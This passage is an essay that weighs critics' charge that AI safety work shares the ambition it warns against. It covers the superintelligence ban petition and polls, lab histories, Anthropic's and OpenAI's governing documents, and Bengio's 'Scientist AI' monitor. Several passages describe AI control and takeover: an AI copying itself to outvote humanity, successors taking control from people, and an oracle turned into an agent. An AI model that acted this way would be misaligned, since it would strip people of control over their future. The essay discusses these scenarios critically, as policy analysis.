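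He applies this to CEV, which counts every living human and nobody else. If the world already contained artificial minds that deserved moral concern, excluding them because they weren't human would be speciesism. Excluding them because their values differed from ours would avoid that charge, but the same reasoning could exclude many humans, and eventually everyone except the programmers. He is inclined to extend some respect even to sophisticated agents that may not be conscious, partly because nobody understands consciousness well enough to let so much depend on it.

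Including them would cause its own problems. A person who wants more votes for her side has to persuade people or raise children, but an AI could outnumber humanity overnight by copying itself ten billion times. The copies could share a single vote, but they might soon develop different opinions, as identical twins do. Carlsmith admits that the details are difficult. He also doesn't think tolerance is enough for a good future, since love, joy and even consciousness could die out in a world where everyone's property was respected. Someone who cares about those things must have enough power to protect them.

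The charge partly succeeds. It counts against designs that would give artificial minds no moral standing, however much those minds could suffer or want. Yudkowsky hoped the first superintelligence would have no subjective experience. Such a system would partly avoid this problem, since it would probably have no interest in freedom that anyone could violate. But the charge doesn't show that people must hand over the world, or that they wrong a machine by wanting it to be kind.

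### Where the religious charge agrees

Ng, who compared superintelligence to the Tower of Babel, wants AI to stay below humanity in an order that God established. Page calls much the same wish a prejudice. They can't both be right about whether AI should rank below humanity. An obedient superintelligence would suit Ng's order fairly well but offend Page, while one that went its own way would satisfy Page but be the usurper Ng fears. Many believers would also think successionists prouder than people who work on alignment, because successionists hope to create humanity's heir and to decide that humanity is finished. Sigal Samuel, as a guest on the Vox podcast The Gray Area, said that successionism itself borrows from old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

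Sutton and the religious and humanist critics agree more about control. Sutton warned Patel against feeling "entitlement" to have the future go our way because we were here first, and advised people to attend to their own lives and families instead of trying to control the universe. A priest could give most of the same advice. Sandel's criticism of parents who design their children is similar, and Dorobantu, the Orthodox theologian, was ready to welcome an artificial person as a neighbour. None of them would want Scott Alexander's Gardener to arrange everything according to a human plan.

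A believer who distrusts the wish to control everything has a reason not to build a superintelligence at all, whereas Sutton wants to build one and not insist on controlling it. His approach would expose other people to a good deal of risk for the sake of his humility. Giving up control over one's own future may be modest, but Sutton's AI successors would also take control away from people who never agreed to give it up.

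## Whether AI safety work shares the ambition it warns against

Unlike Sutton, most people who work on AI safety want to be able to control a superintelligence, and some want nobody to build one until that is possible. Their critics think this difference is small because people who want a safe superintelligence still want a superintelligence. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what particular advocates and laboratories want to build and whether they would be willing to stop.

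### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose polling Sigal Samuel cited, launched a one-sentence petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who have very different hopes for AI, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only if there were both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

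Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number above 50,000 soon afterwards. The petition's page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō. The religious signatories include the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, the actor and humanist Stephen Fry, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

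They give conflicting reasons, which Hardin (2026) collects in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio explains what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Fry thinks a superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus needed to lift the prohibition, so it would be permanent. Moore calls the project immoral as well as dangerous, but doesn't say whether it would still be immoral if it were safe.

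Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, comes closest to making the charge of hubris. He says that superintelligence "without proper safeguards" could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". This wording suggests that proper safeguards would remove the hubris, so he seems to mean recklessness rather than trespass beyond human limits.

The ban is therefore a postponement for Bengio and close to a refusal for Fry. They could sign the same sentence because they agree about what governments should do now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it as a postponement and titled his post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But someone who never wants superintelligence can also sign in good faith and then withhold their "buy-in" forever. The sentence doesn't specify how much support is enough or whether Americans could give it on behalf of Indians.

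The condition "controllably", read literally, rules out a sovereign AI that nobody could overrule, however kind it was, so the ban would never lift for coherent extrapolated volition. It could lift for a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, which would answer Sparrow's complaint about the machine but not his likely complaint about the owners. The demand for public support partly answers Pope Leo's objection that a few people would choose the machine's values. Neither condition would reassure Jonas, who worried about what would happen after a technology had worked and people had come to like it.

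### What the public told the pollsters

Alongside the petition, the institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The 64% whom Samuel cited include both people who reject superhuman AI outright and people who would postpone it, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* explains. About 30% of respondents think nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

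The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of respondents wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who gave any other answer, including people who were happy to leave development to normal business.

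The pollsters also asked which dangers were good reasons not to build superhuman AI. About 66% of respondents chose human extinction, and 65% chose the replacement of human decision-making. An aligned superintelligence might avoid the first and still cause the second, so many ordinary people may share the critics' objection to building superintelligence even if alignment succeeds. This is weak evidence, though, because between 61% and 66% of respondents chose each danger on the list. People who disliked the whole idea may have agreed with every reason they were offered.

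### Safety work that builds nothing

Later campaigns have been firmer about control. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and several trade unions. Its text, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence and adds an unconditional rule that "Humanity must remain in control".

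In September 2026, after a week of debate about AI at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) asked governments for more practical measures in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre, who now runs the Future of Life Institute, wants licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The same week, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot".

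The charge that AI safety work shares the ambition it warns against applies, if at all, only to people who do the work in order to build superintelligence. A government inspector who refuses a licence, for example, does safety work without trying to create a god.

### Laboratories founded in the name of safety

The critics have better evidence in the history of the leading laboratories. Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, with $2.25 million.

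Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start it, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. OpenAI began as a nonprofit to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2021 a group of its staff left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. The founders of both companies hoped to make the technology safer, but each new company also added a competitor.

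The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and later wrote *Empire of AI*, thinks safety and ambition were always closely linked there. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she describes "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Both groups believe AGI is coming soon and conclude "that they need to be the ones to control the technology". She also says Altman founded a nonprofit because he couldn't match Google's money and needed another way to attract staff.

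Hao's remark about control describes lab staff well, but it doesn't fit a doomer who wants nobody to have the technology. She also said in 2025 that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could develop AGI. AI progress since then has weakened that claim, but her point about control doesn't depend on it.

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as a physicist, makes a similar charge, of hubris as a vice, in *More Everything Forever* (2025). The book opens with Yudkowsky's own hopes for humanity, which include "perfect health, immortality", as Farrell (2025) notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. Konstantinou reports that Becker has called Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares "useful idiots" who indulge the same fantasies as the executives they oppose. Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that belief in superintelligence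 gives technology leaders "moral absolution" and a promise of "transcending all possible boundaries", including legal limits and death.

Becker's best argument is about what would happen if the work succeeded. Altman has suggested building a superintelligence and asking it for three things that would solve climate change. Becker answered that the main obstacle is political, so a superintelligence could solve the problem only by taking over the world. He exaggerates a little, since a machine could invent cheaper clean energy, which would make the politics easier. But if two countries disagree about which of them should close its coal mines, better technology may not settle the dispute. A machine would then have to persuade or overrule one of them.

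### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give the most sweeping version of the charge. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many people in these movements hope that enhanced or digital minds will spread through space. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind the race to AGI to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarises their paper, they think AGI's builders talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" in order to evade accountability. Torres has also written that effective altruists, many of whom work on AI safety, and the accelerationists who oppose them have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

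AI safety's intellectual ancestry shows little by itself, just as Lemaître's priesthood shows little about the Big Bang. Someone who wants to stop a machine from killing her children needn't care about digital minds or want to breed cleverer people. The acronym TESCREAL also groups people who want a worldwide ban with people who want to go faster. In his review of Becker's book, Ćirković adds that any future, good or bad, depends on managing the risks of extinction. He is right, but people can manage those risks without wanting to colonise the galaxy.

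The complaint about accountability has some independent support. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of large technology companies. However, its sample ends in September 2024 and excludes blogs and books, where much of the debate takes place.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. An engineer can test a lift because she knows how many people it has to carry, but she can't test a machine that is supposed to do everything. This warning about failure is sensible, but it doesn't explain what would be wrong with an all-purpose machine that turned out to be safe.

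Konstantinou worries "not that alignment is impossible, but that alignment is possible", because an aligned superintelligence might serve the values of a few executives, investors and military leaders. A more obedient machine would give these people more power, so safety researchers who made it more obedient would be helping them, even if the researchers had no wish to rule anyone.

### What each group would still build

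Four positions remain once people say what they would build and when.

| Who | What they would build now | What they might build later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nothing that could lead to superintelligence | An aligned superintelligence |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | More and more capable AI under human oversight | AI with more independence, if people come to trust it |
| Bengio | AI that explains and predicts but has no goals | Superintelligence, if it is safe and the public agrees |
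| People who want it never built | Tools for particular tasks | Better tools |

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, but he still holds the older hope. The Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* quotes him as saying that "there's literally nothing else our species can bet on" to settle the galaxies. So the critics are right about his goal, and most objections to success apply to it. But after about two decades on the project, he asked everyone to stop, including people who shared his aims, whereas someone who mainly wanted mastery would probably have found a reason to continue.

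### The laboratories' own documents

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He expected to be accused of hubris, and criticised AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". But he also recommended that a coalition of democracies use powerful AI to gain a clear advantage over its rivals. That plan would still concentrate a great deal of power, though not in one company.

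Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its AI, Claude, to have. It says that a person who can finish their work faster "is often better able to direct the course of their own life". It also says that people who seized power illegitimately used to need "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help too, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The company also hopes to avoid, for now, giving any AI "irrevocable forms of high-stakes power".

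OpenAI revised its equivalent document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including "human agency". Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, so models should serve what people value, under human oversight and within limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

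Both companies therefore reject the ruling machine that many critics describe, at least for the present. An AI that follows human intent is closer to Bostrom's genie than to his sovereign. Anthropic also takes Konstantinou's worry seriously, since it hopes Claude would refuse to help with a coup. But each company has final authority over its own document and could rewrite it, so Pope Leo's question about who decides remains. These promises also limit what the machine may do, but they don't answer the objection to making it.

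### An intelligence without goals

Bengio wants to avoid that kind of power by building a machine that doesn't act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no aims of its own. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use them to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer.

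The Scientist AI could also guard other AI systems. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers wants to delete some old files. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would harm anyone, and the deletion would not go ahead if that probability were above a limit people had set.

The system Bengio and his colleagues propose is an oracle in Bostrom's terms, so objections to rule by a machine mostly don't apply to it. It also fits Bengio's refusal, in his interview with Samuel, to let any machine decide what people want. The worry about moral deskilling would remain if people asked the oracle how to live. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best serve some goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to study whether people could build safe superintelligent agents, so their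 proposal too leaves open the possibility of building such agents.

People who want superintelligence never to be built avoid the charge most completely. Sparrow, who wanted research towards it treated like weapons development, roughly holds this view, as do the 30% of Americans in the poll. Most people with this view would still welcome a program that designs cancer drugs, but it is hard for them to say where tools end and superintelligence begins. If a company put excellent tools for medicine, law, engineering and war behind a single chat window, the result might be very close to what they wanted to forbid.

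### If others will build it anyway

Laboratories usually defend themselves by pointing to their rivals. Anthropic's constitution calls the company's position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the front. On this defence, a safety-minded laboratory can build powerful AI without sharing the ambition behind it, just as a doctor can join an army without wanting war.

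Whether a careful laboratory makes everyone safer by joining the race depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the laboratory stays out. If it joins, it has a 50% chance of finishing first, and its own machine would carry a 10% risk. The extra competition makes its rivals hurry, which raises the risk from their machines to *r*. The total risk is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × *r*. This is less than 20% only if *r* is below 30%, so joining helps only if it raises the risk from the rivals' machines by less than 10 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, and the founders of a laboratory have an interest in believing the hopeful ones.

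The defence seems more urgent if superintelligence is near. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported a similar forecast from his co-founder. Both forecasts concern AGI, which developers generally expect before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A near date leaves little time to negotiate a treaty, but also little time to solve alignment.

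Catholic moral theology has long distinguished two ways of contributing to a wrong that others would commit anyway. In *formal* cooperation the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, and in *material* cooperation the helper does not. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation can be acceptable for a serious enough reason. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour, and who would be relieved if governments closed the whole industry, cooperates materially at most. A founder who hopes to bring about a country of geniuses shares the aim, so if making a superintelligence is wrong in itself, the existence of rivals doesn't excuse the founder.

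The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a secular version of the problem in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Williams thought that judging the choice only by its results would mean George should accept, and would leave out how much it matters that *he* would be making the weapons. However, George's integrity seems a poor reason to let many more people die. If taking the job would save thousands of lives, most of us would want him to take it.

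Another humanist answer is that nothing is inevitable if people can still decide against it. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned one. Superintelligence would be harder to stop because it could bring far more money and military power. Konstantinou adds that as AI becomes more efficient, a forbidden project might run in a small data centre that inspectors would struggle to find. Many people oppose superintelligence but expect it to be built. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected anyone to prevent it.

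Anthropic's constitution concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. A company that believes this has a reason to work for such coordination, and to slow down if its rivals agree to do the same. OpenAI made a harder promise in its 2018 charter, which said that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping such a promise would be good evidence that a laboratory cared more about humanity receiving the benefits than about providing them itself, but no leading laboratory has yet stopped competing in order to help a rival.
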